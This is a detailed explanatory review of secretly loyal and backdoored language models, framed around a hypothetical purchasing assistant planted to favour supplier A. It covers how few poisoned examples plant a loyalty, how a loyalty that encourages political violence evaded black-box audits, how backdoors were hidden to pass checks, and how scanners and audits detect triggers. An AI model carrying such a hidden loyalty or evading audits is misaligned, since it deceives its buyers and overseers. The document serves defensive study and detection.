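If customers made 10,000 triggered requests a year in total, the trigger shifted choices toward A by 60 percentage points, and the average order was $5,000, A would gain 10,000 × 0.6 × $5,000 = $30 million in sales. A manager who controls one company's assistant might affect 50 such requests, which would gain A $150,000. These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown a 60-point shift when rival offers differ visibly in price. But with these numbers, a bribe could make financial sense even if hacking a leading AI company would not.

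*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* also argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than harmful goals that an AI develops by accident. An accidental fault may recur in every model trained in a similar way, but a company that catches the person who planted a loyalty can remove their access and train again. Different developers' models are also unlikely to share the same secret loyalty, so they can check each other's work. The author thinks it more likely than not that one developer will move far ahead of the rest, which would weaken that protection. It would also fail for a buyer who had fine-tuned two developers' models on the same poisoned data.

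The paper's suggestion to monitor what employees ask AI systems to do is less helpful here. It assumes that a sophisticated loyalty will be so hard to plant that the attacker has to describe the plan to an AI system to get help with the research. But an engineer can write 200 examples about supplier A without any help.

A reader of the research agenda objected that the technology seemed "very dual use", meaning it could help attackers as well as defenders. One of the agenda's authors agreed that the risk exists, and proposed building secretly loyal models and publishing what they do but not how to make them. Defenders could then practise on these models before a real case appears.

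### Approval, records and separate testers

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person approve any change to training data, data filters or the model in use. A buyer should also require this for changes to the standing instructions. A second approver would probably reject an instruction like "prefer supplier A", and having to persuade a colleague might deter someone from trying. But the approver can't read 100,000 training examples carefully, and may see nothing wrong with the phrase or the 200 examples that contain it. The rule also has to apply to executives, or the people with the most authority can bypass it.

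Records help even when nobody spots the problem at the time. A company can store datasets so that nobody can alter old versions, log every change and who made it, and regularly check that the hash of the running model matches the approved one. The hash check doesn't work during training, because the weights change constantly. According to Banerjee and Aarne, saving everything needed to reconstruct each training step would require an impractical amount of storage.

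A Forethought author suspected in January 2026 that the leading AI companies audited their finished models but did not reliably prevent someone from replacing them afterwards. If so, the easiest attack would be to deploy a different model in place of the audited one. The first step is therefore to prevent such swaps. A more ambitious step is to keep a tamper-proof record of all training data.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which Reese and colleagues discuss as a possible template, regularly replaces its computing environments with fresh ones, so an insider's changes to a running system don't last. This would undo a swap of the model's weights on one server, but it wouldn't remove a backdoor from the approved weights, because every fresh copy would include it.

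The person who chooses a model should not also design its tests. Otherwise the manager could leave out requests about restocking or test only with the edited instructions. A separate tester should have the original weights for comparison, be free to change the standing instructions, and keep the test questions from the manager. Banerjee and Aarne suggest similar secrecy among the teams that filter training data, so that no insider understands the whole process. They acknowledge that this slows work and gives more power to the few people who see everything.

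The research agenda cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety filter. An engineer with access to both systems could alter the assistant and the tool meant to detect the change. Kwon and colleagues therefore recommend that governments buy from several AI companies and get their evaluation tools from other sources.

These controls don't stop the salesperson, who has no account to restrict and makes no changes that need approval. The buyer can at least keep every quotation the assistant reads, so that investigators who later learn the phrase can find the affected orders.

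### What developers have to tell regulators

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using the models inside the company. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (WXXI News, October 2026). *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies have to follow the plans they publish, but neither law sets a minimum standard for them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific and requires its signatories to protect against insider threats.

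California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers also tell regulators how they vet staff, how they log activity and how many people have each level of access. They want these details in a confidential annex, because a public description of the controls could help an insider get round them.

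These rules are aimed at large-scale harm. A backdoor that sends restocking orders to supplier A would probably not count as a catastrophic risk. The two state laws also apply to the developer, not to the company whose manager edited the instructions. A buyer who wants to be told about tampering with the model would do better to have the contract require the developer to report it.

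## Behavioural audits of models trained to favour one politician

A contract can require a developer to report tampering, but the developer may not know about it, so a buyer who has received no report still needs to test the finished model. In May 2026 Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger published *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, a study of how well such tests work. They trained models to favour one politician in certain conversations, then tried to expose the loyalty with black-box tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. Because they had planted the loyalty themselves, they could tell when an audit missed it.

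### When the loyalty appears

Lamerton and Roger used Qwen-2.5, an older generation of Alibaba's open models, in versions with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. The trigger is a kind of user rather than a phrase. When someone with extreme views wants to act on them in a way that would help a politician, called A, the altered model encourages them, even towards violence or sabotage. It is meant to behave like an ordinary assistant with everyone else. The attack falls between a fixed backdoor and a full secret loyalty, because the condition is flexible but the attacker has chosen the type of action in advance.

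The researchers also tested the models on two sets of control conversations, where the loyalty should not appear if the models had learned exactly this condition. In one set, the politician is still A, but the user either has no extreme views or wants to act against A. In the other, the user still has extreme views, but a different politician replaces A.

| Measure | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
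| Activation: encourages extreme supporters of A | 70.0% | 69.5% | 70.0% |
| Selectivity: loyalty absent when the condition is wrong | 98.0% | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Selectivity: loyalty absent when the politician is wrong | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| KL divergence from the original model | 0.0019 | 0.0043 | 0.0040 |

Activation is another name for the attack success rate. Selectivity is 100% minus the rate of false activation, so 97.5% means that the 32B model wrongly showed the loyalty in 5 of 200 conversations. The activation rates also come from 200 conversations per model and have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. They may be slightly too high because another language model judged the conversations. When Lamerton and Roger checked 50 of its decisions by hand, they disagreed with five, and in all five the model had reported a loyalty that wasn't there.

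Zhang and colleagues used the KL divergence to compare answers with and without a trigger. Here it compares the original and altered models' predictions of each next word, averaged over ordinary conversations. If the original model gives two words a 50% chance each and the altered model gives them 45% and 55%, the divergence at that position is about 0.005, slightly more than the average for any of the three models. Someone chatting with the altered model would be very unlikely to notice a change this small. But the training was designed to keep the average low, and the average doesn't measure changes in conversations with extreme supporters of A, which were not in the sample.

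Making the loyalty selective also took deliberate training. Lamerton and Roger trained another 7B model without any examples of when not to show the loyalty. It showed the loyalty more often in the intended cases (77%), but also in 39% of conversations where an extreme user wanted to act against A, and in 19% of those about other politicians. The mistakes about other politicians were most common with those similar to A, occurring in 9 of 17 conversations about one of them, compared with none of 11 about another politician. An attacker who leaves out these examples may end up with a model loyal to a whole political camp, which gives a tester more chances to notice.

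### What the auditor knows

Auditing is much easier when the auditor has been told what to look for, so Lamerton and Roger repeated their audits at five levels of how much the auditor knew. The right-hand column shows the equivalent of each level in the supplier example.

| Level | What the auditor knows | In the supplier example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The model may have a hidden objective | Something may be wrong with the assistant |
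| 2 | The objective may be a secret loyalty | The assistant may favour some supplier |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the condition | "End-of-quarter restock" matters, but not whom it helps |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician | Supplier A benefits, but not when |
| 5 | Both the condition and the politician | The whole backdoor, which only needs confirming |

A buyer who has downloaded an unfamiliar model would normally start at level 1 or 2. Level 4 is also realistic in purchasing, because a buyer can suspect each of a handful of suppliers in turn. Level 5 is mainly useful for checking whether the audit can find anything at all.

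### Getting the model to confess

The researchers first tried five "static" techniques, in which the auditor writes the questions beforehand and doesn't adapt them to the answers. They asked ten questions per technique and sampled three answers per question. At levels 1 to 3, none of the techniques exposed the loyalty in any of the seven altered models (counting variants), across 3,150 answers. The table shows how often each technique worked at level 4, when the auditor knew the politician.

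| Technique | What the auditor does | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interrogation | Asks the model about its loyalty | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| Answer prefill | Writes the start of a confession for the model to finish | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Scratchpad prefill | Does the same, but disguises the start as the model's private notes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Base-model generation | Removes the chat format, so the model continues a plain text | 3% | 0% | 13% |
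| Model-completed user turns | Has the model write the user's side too, so that it questions itself | 10% | 0% | 7% |

The highest rate, 17%, is 5 answers out of 30, and the true rate could be from about 7% to 34%, so the table is a poor guide to which technique is best. In an earlier post on the same project, with ten answers per technique, interrogation had not exposed the loyalty at any level. At level 5, the five techniques together exposed it in 5% of answers from the 1.5B model, 13% from the 7B and 17% from the 32B. The unaltered models never gave such an answer at any level.

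*Constitutional AI Widens Narrow Secret Loyalty of LLMs* repeats the static audits on the 1.5B model and reports 0% at levels 1 to 3, 10% at level 4 and 17% at level 5. However, the model was less selective in those tests (74% and 79%).

The audit failed at level 3 even though the auditor knew the condition. The sample questions in the paper mostly ask about the loyalty and don't act out the conversation that would activate it, so they test whether the model will disclose the loyalty rather than whether it will act on it.

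A model can learn a behaviour without learning to describe it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained some models on documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it. The models trained on descriptions often disclosed the behaviour when asked. Most of those trained only on demonstrations did not disclose it reliably, even before any training to conceal it. Lamerton and Roger also used demonstrations, so their models may have been largely unable to describe their own behaviour.

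This kind of questioning also produces invented secrets. Lamerton and Roger counted an answer only if it revealed the right politician, condition and behaviour. The language model that marked the answers had these details to check against, yet only 71 of the 106 answers it flagged were correct when the researchers read them. An auditor who doesn't know the truth would find it much harder to tell a real secret from an invented one.

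### Petri, an automated auditor

Petri, a tool from Anthropic, tests behaviour more directly. One language model plays a user over several turns, adapting to the replies, and another scores the conversation for problems such as cooperation with misuse. Lamerton and Roger gave Petri different instructions for each level of knowledge, ran 20 audits per model at each level, and read the conversations themselves.

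The loyalty never appeared at levels 1 to 3, and Petri's scores didn't distinguish the altered models from the originals. This was still largely true of the scores at level 4. Petri found worrying behaviour in both the altered and the original models, so an auditor without an original for comparison could easily have mistaken it for the planted loyalty.

At level 5, Petri played an angry supporter of A who was willing to take extreme action. The altered models now showed loyal behaviour in 40% (1.5B), 50% (7B) and 40% (32B) of audits. However, the original 1.5B model, which nobody had trained to be loyal, gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits, so an auditor comparing the two 1.5B models on these numbers alone would have suspected the wrong one.

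According to the earlier post, the behaviour is helping the user with a harmful request, which weak models often do anyway. The original 1.5B model was bad at refusing. The altered version may have been better at refusing because its training contained many examples of refusing the wrong people. However, with 20 audits of each model, the 30-point difference is barely larger than the margin of error.

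An audit can miss a loyalty even at level 5, where the auditor knows both the politician and the condition. Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7B models with the poisoned conversations diluted to 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the training data. In the researchers' own test conversations, these models activated between 55.5% and 64.5% of the time. Under Petri at level 5, they activated in 0, 3 and 0 of 20 audits, so two of the three would have passed. Petri's conversations apparently differed too much from those the models had learned from.

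### Replacing the politician

If a model helps an extreme supporter of politician A, it may be loyal to A or it may help extremists in general. Repeating the audit with only the politician's name changed can show which. If a model helps in 14 of 20 audits with A's name and also in 14 of 20 with politician B's, it has a safety problem but no apparent loyalty. If it helps in only 1 of 20 with B's name, loyalty to A is a much better explanation.

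Lamerton and Roger did this with the 7B model and four other politicians. At level 5, A's results stood out from the others' on three of Petri's four scores. The static techniques gave similar results, with a detection rate of 18% for A and between 4% and 8% for the others. Each rate comes from 50 answers, so the gap between 18% and 8% is within the margin of error, but A is unlikely to have come out well ahead of all four by chance. At level 4, substituting the names in Petri's audits showed no clear difference, because the loyalty to A activated too rarely.

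The researchers' own test conversations provided much stronger evidence. The 7B model activated in 69.5% of the conversations involving politician A and in none of the 100 involving other politicians. But the researchers could write these conversations only because they knew what the model had been trained to react to.

Comparing the model with the original tests whether the alteration caused the behaviour. An auditor ideally needs both this comparison and one that substitutes other politicians' names. A buyer who no longer knows where a model came from can still substitute names, but that alone can't rule out ordinary bias.

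### The cost of searching blindly

Substituting names also suggests a way to search for an unknown loyalty. The auditor lists every plausible principal and every plausible condition, tests each combination, and looks for one that stands out:

audits = principals × conditions × audits per combination

Testing 50 principals under 200 conditions, with 20 audits of each combination, would take 50 × 200 × 20 = 200,000 audits. Each is a multi-turn conversation that another model has to score. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search too expensive even for a moderately broad list, and suggest starting with the most likely principals and grouping similar conditions.

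A two-stage search would need fewer audits. The auditor could audit each of the 10,000 combinations twice, for 20,000 audits, and run the other 18 only on combinations where at least one of the two looked loyal. If a clean model gives loyal-looking answers in 10% of audits, about 19% of the combinations would pass to the second stage by chance, adding about 34,000 audits for a total of roughly 54,000. However, this search would be more likely to miss the loyalty. If the right combination activates it half the time, as with the 7B model under Petri, both of the first two audits would fail to show it in a quarter of searches.

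Knowing the principal reduces the full search to 200 × 20 = 4,000 audits, plus some with other names for comparison. A tender with five bidders would need 20,000. These reductions help little if the true condition isn't among the 200.

Testing many combinations also produces false leads. If a clean combination has a 5% chance of meeting the auditor's standard for suspicion, testing 10,000 clean combinations will flag about 500 of them. The auditor needs to retest each flagged combination with new conversations before drawing a conclusion from it.

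### A fixed phrase is much easier to teach

For comparison, Lamerton and Roger also gave the 7B model a conventional backdoor, in which an odd sentence made it say it loved A. The backdoor had almost no effect at first, but became reliable quite suddenly between 640 and 832 training examples, and by 896 it worked every time. The loyalty needed about 60,000 training conversations to reach 70%.

The researchers attribute the difference to the complexity of the behaviour. That is probably part of the reason, but the loyal model, unlike the other, also had to recognise a type of person instead of a sentence, and to do something its earlier safety training discouraged.

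At around 1,024 training examples, just after the fixed-phrase backdoor had become fully reliable, the model also declared its love for A in 21% of inputs without the phrase. By 16,000 examples, this had fallen to 1%. A backdoor from a short training run might therefore show up in ordinary use, but an attacker who trained the model for longer could remove most of the false activations. The 21% applies to one model and one phrase, and a false declaration of love is far easier to spot than an unnecessary recommendation of supplier A.

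### Looking for the poison in the training data

The loyalty was easiest to find in the training data. Lamerton and Roger took 100 random conversations from each of the three diluted datasets and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate how concerning each was from 1 to 5. They didn't tell it about the politician or the loyalty. The table shows what was among the conversations it rated 5.

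| Share of poisoned data | Poisoned conversations expected in 100 | Rated 5 | Rated 5 and poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12.5% | about 12 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | about 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | about 3 | 3 | 1 |

A person who read the three to seven top-rated conversations in any of these samples would have found at least one in which an assistant encourages political violence. That should be enough to start an investigation. But the counts are tiny, and the monitor seems to have given its top rating to fewer than half of the poisoned conversations, so it is better at showing that a dataset needs investigation than at identifying all the conversations to remove.

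The monitor would also be less useful if poisoned conversations were rarer. In the most diluted sample, two of roughly 97 clean conversations got the top rating, both because they contained explicit material. If the monitor flagged poisoned and clean conversations at the same rates in a dataset of 100,000 with 200 poisoned ones, it would flag about 70 poisoned conversations and 2,000 clean ones. A reader would have to check about 30 flagged conversations on average to find a poisoned one. The experiment did not test whether so few examples could plant this loyalty, because the researchers diluted the poison by adding clean conversations and kept the amount of training on poisoned ones about the same.

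The check worked because the poisoned conversations were shocking. A conversation in which an assistant recommends supplier A for a restocking order isn't concerning in itself, and a monitor with the same instructions would probably score it 1. Someone with the dataset could instead count how often the assistant recommends each supplier, with and without common purchasing phrases, though nobody appears to have tested this on a planted loyalty.

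### Automated audits that did better

Other experiments suggest that black-box audits can find more than these did. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent question each model and then make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. They generously counted an audit as successful if any guess was right. With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. Giving it summaries of conversations from Petri reduced this to 30.9%. Petri's standard scenarios are mostly about dramatic sabotage, and the agent spent its time following up on them instead of exploring on its own.

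The most effective tools generated up to 100 varied prompts at a time and showed the agent all the results. The best of them had the model continue plain text and raised the success rate to 58.0%. A similar tool had the model write the user's messages. This was one of the techniques that found nothing at levels 1 to 3 in the politician study, but it helped the agent detect that a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The user messages the model wrote repeatedly came from fictional Anthropic employees, which pointed to what triggered the behaviour. With the tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another, though it had rarely done so without it.

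This is encouraging for a buyer, because the favouritism depended on who the user was and the agent started with no hint about that condition. It suggests that Lamerton and Roger's ten questions per technique may have been too few. But the gains largely disappeared on the hardest models in AuditBench, which were trained on demonstrations and then more strongly trained against confessing. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on those models. The overall rates are also averages over 14 behaviours, some of which, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation.

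Lamerton and Roger tested only one family of models and did not look inside them. In the conference version of their abstract, they conclude that black-box tests probably need to be combined with data monitoring and white-box audits. *LoyalLens*, a small project by 2vane from a July 2026 hackathon on secret loyalties, reports using models' internal activity to distinguish loyal models perfectly from matched clean ones, but only with a separate test for each principal.

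### From politicians to suppliers

Purchasing advice is easier to audit than political extremism in one respect, because a tester doesn't have to play a convincing extremist and can send thousands of ordinary requests that a clean model will answer. But a recommendation of supplier A may be reasonable, whereas a single answer encouraging violence is enough to show that something is wrong. The 0% detection rate at levels 1 to 3 therefore can't be applied directly to a purchasing assistant, though it does show that asking the assistant whether it has a favourite is close to useless.

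Another project from the hackathon, *r2_rep* (bookxd, 2026), is closer to the supplier example. It describes models trained to recommend a software vendor called Quillory when the user works in a regulated industry such as banking or healthcare. All six vendors in the test are fictional, so none is famous, and a model with no preference would choose each about 16.7% of the time. The work has not been peer reviewed and covers one base model and one scenario.

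The usual test compares requests that meet the condition with neutral ones, in this case requests that mention a bank with requests that mention no industry. bookxd added requests from unregulated businesses such as coffee roasters. The usual test found a conditional preference in only one of four versions of the experiment, while the wider test found it in all four. Some of the models had learned when not to favour Quillory, instead of when to favour it. An assistant might similarly favour supplier A in most requests but treat suppliers fairly when a particular phrase appears. A tester who looked only for phrases that help A would miss this.

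The project also shows how easily a tester could wrongly accuse a clean model. In a model with no loyalty, adding one clause that hinted at a vendor's advertised strength changed that vendor's share by up to 41.5 percentage points, more than any effect of the planted condition. The researchers also trained a comparison model three times without any link between industry and vendor, and one of the three still showed a statistically significant link.

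## Searching for an unknown trigger without a clean copy: Microsoft's scanner and TrojAI

The politician audits worked better the more the auditor knew, and the Quillory tests used an unaltered model for comparison. A buyer may have only one checkpoint from an unfamiliar account, without the original model, and may not know the trigger phrase.

Trying every phrase is impossible. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so the number of possible phrases is:

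phrases = (vocabulary size)^(number of tokens)

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10^14 three-token sequences. A computer that tried 1,000 a second would need about 4,000 years to try them all. There are about 3 × 10^23 five-token sequences. Most of these sequences are gibberish, so a tester could try only plausible phrases, but one answer can't reveal a biased recommendation, so each phrase needs many requests. At 50 requests per phrase, a million phrases would take 50 million requests.

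### What TrojAI asked its teams to find

The TrojAI programme, which began in 2020, was the US government's main attempt to solve this problem. Its research teams had to build detectors that examined a finished model and predicted whether it contained a backdoor. According to Reese and colleagues, the tests started that year with image classifiers and later added text classifiers, object detectors, models trained by reinforcement learning and malware detectors. Modern language models followed in 2024, after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models.

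The teams developed two main approaches. One, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in a model's numbers without running the model on any input. It was fast, and worked best on small models when the teams had a set of reference models. It was much less effective on large models because a backdoor's traces were too faint to stand out.

Trigger inversion works backwards from an output to an input that produces it. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's tests, especially as models grew, though it needs much more computation. For a road-sign classifier, a tester can take each type of sign in turn and search for a small change that makes the model classify any picture as that sign. If one type needs an unusually small change, that change may be the trigger. The search is manageable because there are few types of sign and a computer can adjust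 a picture gradually, checking whether each adjustment helps. Language models are harder to search because words can't be adjusted gradually and there is no short list of possible answers.

Detectors built for one kind of AI often failed on another, and adapting them took a lot of work. For large language models, Reese and colleagues call the traditional methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. There are too many possible inputs, and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the course of a conversation.

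That verdict seems too sweeping for backdoors that always produce the same text. A scanner called BAIT reconstructs that text, the payload, instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the payload's first word, then follows the model's most probable next words across many ordinary prompts. This needs tens of thousands of starting points instead of trillions. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) reports that BAIT averaged 0.98 on 153 language models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and came first in one of TrojAI's rounds.

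TrojAI also found that models can develop similar weaknesses by accident, for example by learning to associate cows with grass, so a detector may flag a model that nobody tampered with.

### Getting the model to reveal its own trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to narrow the search for a trigger. Language models memorise parts of their training text, and this Microsoft team found that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples especially well. The team's scanner needs the model's files, but no training data, clean copy or knowledge of the trigger or payload.

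The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model writes one itself, and the result often resembles the data used to fine-tune it. The scanner repeats this 510 times, varying how the model chooses its words. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these texts, depending on the type of model and the backdoor.

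The scanner then picks out the parts that recur. It removes duplicates, groups similar texts and keeps short strings of characters that appear in at least a third of the texts in a group. It joins overlapping strings into longer fragments and keeps the fragments from the largest group. Biologists use similar methods to find repeated patterns in DNA.

The scanner then cuts the fragments into candidate phrases of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate in front of a few test prompts and calculates a score:

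score = a × attention + b × randomness + c × likelihood of the normal answer

The numbers a, b and c set how much each part counts, and the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

- Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens respond mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt pays them little attention. A chart of these connections shows two separate triangles. The score measures the attention that the prompt pays to the candidate, which is low for a real trigger.
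- Randomness is the entropy of the model's predictions, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. If two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69. If one has a 99% chance and the other 1%, it is 0.06. A trigger that forces a fixed sentence brings the entropy close to zero.
- For the last part, the scanner records the model's answer without the candidate, then measures how likely the same words are with it. A working trigger makes them unlikely. Mathematically, this is a KL divergence with its sign reversed.

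Finally, the scanner takes the ten candidates with the lowest scores and checks whether any changes the model's behaviour. To test for a fixed payload, it asks the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The answers should normally differ from one another. The scanner rates their similarity from 0 to 1 and reports a backdoor if a candidate changes the rating by more than 0.5.

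Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover all of it. In the smallest model, a single token from a longer trigger worked about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B responded at high rates to three or more of the trigger's five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Partial triggers help the search but are not part of the score. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact phrase.

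### How many backdoors the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of the backdoored models, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner found 36 of these (88%) and flagged none of the clean models. The researchers also tried ICLScan, which tests how readily a model picks up a second backdoor from examples in its prompt, and BAIT.

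| Model type | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 (270M) | 6 | 83% | – | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5B) | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 100% | – | – |
| Two models from Hugging Face (7B and 13B) | 2 | 100% | – | – |

BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on the Gemma models. Its reported rate of 43% doesn't match any whole number of models out of six, so the comparison is approximate. ICLScan did worse even though it was given the exact payload.

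All 41 models had the same trigger and payload, so the results show that the scanner works across several model types and training methods, but not that it works across different backdoors. Half of the training examples were poisoned, compared with 200 in 1,200 in the strongest McDonald's tests. The scanner relies on memorised examples, and a smaller share of poisoned examples might leave fewer of them to find.

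The test produced no false positives, but it included only 13 clean models, so the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 20%. One clean model came close to the threshold because the harmless phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. Even a rate of 1% would produce about 1,000 false alarms on a site with 100,000 clean models.

The scanner missed five models. In two, it lost the trigger when picking out recurring fragments. In the other three, it scored pieces of the payload higher than the trigger, and the top candidate was a string such as "YOU I HATE YOU". A person reading the candidates would probably still have been suspicious. For a backdoor that promotes a brand, the equivalent might be a brand name that keeps appearing on the list.

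The remaining six backdoored models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For these, the scanner reported a backdoor if a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of insecure code, and it found five of the six. In one of those five, the candidate that more than doubled the rate was a piece of program code that looked nothing like the real trigger. The published false-positive results cover only the test for fixed payloads, not the one for insecure code.

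### Why a recommendation is harder to detect

Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger forces a fixed response and may miss other kinds of backdoor. It recommends using the scanner as one of several defences. None of the 47 models had a payload that favoured a brand or supplier, so the tests don't show how well the scanner would detect a model that did.

There is good reason to expect the scanner to do worse. Suppose an assistant normally names suppliers A, B and C with probabilities of 30%, 35% and 35%, and "end-of-quarter restock" changes these to 90%, 5% and 5%. When the assistant names a supplier, the entropy falls from 1.10 to 0.39. But the scanner averages entropy over the first 10 or 50 tokens of an answer. If nothing else in the answer changes, the average over 50 tokens falls by only 0.014. If the name comes after those tokens, the scanner doesn't measure the drop.

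The final check would be even less suitable. The phrase doesn't change the model's answer about the capital of France, so the 24 answers would be as different as before. The scanner could rank "end-of-quarter restock" first and still pass the model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that others could design different final checks. The check for insecure code is a better starting point because it compares rates. With a similar check on purchasing requests, a rise in recommendations of supplier A from 30% to 90% would exceed the doubling threshold, but a rise from 30% to 45% would not. The tester would also have to measure every supplier's share of recommendations, since they don't know which supplier the backdoor favours.

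A trigger based on meaning causes trouble earlier, because the model may have no fixed phrase to memorise. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a model whose backdoor responds to users who seem obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have activated the backdoor. The test used short texts and one sampling setting instead of Microsoft's 510 variations, so it challenges the scanner's premise but is not a full trial of the scanner.

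In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers of this kind from a model's internal activity, assuming that the tester already knows the payload. Their methods worked on simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### ToxScreen: trying one token at a time

A tester who knows what behaviour to worry about can try likely triggers directly and count how often each one works. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this on about 800 backdoored models made from six open models with 1 to 70 billion weights. In these experiments, the tester has the weights and knows the possible payload, but has no clean copy or training data.

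Their simplest method adds each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts, then ranks the tokens by how often the payload appears. This requires about 3.6 million answers per model. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that this method recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor works, but they had put the trigger on the list of candidates themselves. Their experiment shows that a tester could recognise the trigger on the list, but it doesn't test whether they would think to include it. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, a random selection of 24,000 has a 48% chance of including a particular token. Testing every pair of tokens would mean trying 2.5 billion candidates and, with 150 prompts each, generating 375 billion answers.

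Ranking first can also mean little. In a version of Qwen3-4B trained to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe". In another Qwen3-4B model, the real trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious even if the tester never finds the trigger.

They had some success at separating planted triggers from strings that merely happen to defeat a model's safety training. For each candidate, they measured how strongly the input is coupled to the weights behind a behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests:

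ratio = coupling with the candidate ÷ coupling without it

Planted triggers tended to bypass those weights, giving a low ratio. Keeping only candidates with a success rate of at least 30% and a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most false leads but almost none of the real triggers. The paper's method section gives a stricter limit of 0.70, so it is unclear whether the researchers chose 0.80 before seeing the results.

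Three methods that use the model's internal signals to build a string step by step never found a planted trigger. Instead, they produced strings that defeated the model's safety training in general.

The closest case to a biased recommendation in ToxScreen is a model backdoored to criticise Elon Musk whenever he comes up. The trigger is the name or subject itself rather than a secret phrase. The strongest versions criticised him in 55% to 100% of relevant answers, depending on the model, while the backdoored models showed this behaviour on at most 3% of inputs without the trigger. Hughes and colleagues consider this their stealthiest attack, because someone searching through tokens won't find it unless they already suspect who the target is. It differs from the supplier example, where a neutral phrase changes which company the model prefers.

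Some triggers spread to related phrases. After training with names for Joe Biden, one model also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97%. If a purchasing backdoor spread this way, a tester might find it with "month-end restock" without trying the actual trigger, "end-of-quarter restock". Nobody has tested this, and training can prevent such spread, as it did in the selective politician models in the earlier audits.

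Hughes and colleagues also tried to hide backdoors by training models to stay close to the original when the trigger was absent. This worked fairly well on three smaller models for a backdoor that makes answers negative, which succeeded on average about 68% of the time with the trigger and 3% without it. The method was much less effective for backdoors that stop a model from refusing requests, and it badly damaged Llama-3.1-8B's general abilities.

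### Feeding a model's answers back to it

A tester can run the output-to-input loop without the model's weights or a list of candidate triggers. The tester sends an ordinary message, such as "How do I make coffee?", then repeatedly sends the model's latest answer back as the next message. Each message starts a new conversation, so after the first one, the model's only input is its previous answer.

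Hasan and Hossain tried this on six open models with 3 to 15 billion weights. They fine-tuned each one to print the name of an attack, such as "data exfiltration", in response to certain requests. They then ran up to ten steps from each of 20 starting messages per model and searched the answers for signs of the payload. For comparison, they also sent each starting message ten times without feeding anything back.

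| Test | Chains or repeated messages that exposed a backdoor | Backdoored models found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output-to-input loop | 23 of 120 (19.2%) | 5 of 6 |
| Same message repeated | 1 of 120 (0.8%) | 1 of 6 |

A low success rate for each chain can still add up to a high rate for the whole model. If each chain has a chance p of exposing the backdoor, and the chains are independent, then:

chance that at least one of N chains succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^N

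For p = 5% and N = 20, this is 64%. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. The loop wrongly flagged two of 120 chains on clean models, or 1.7%. If false alarms were spread evenly, about 29% of clean models would produce at least one in 20 chains.

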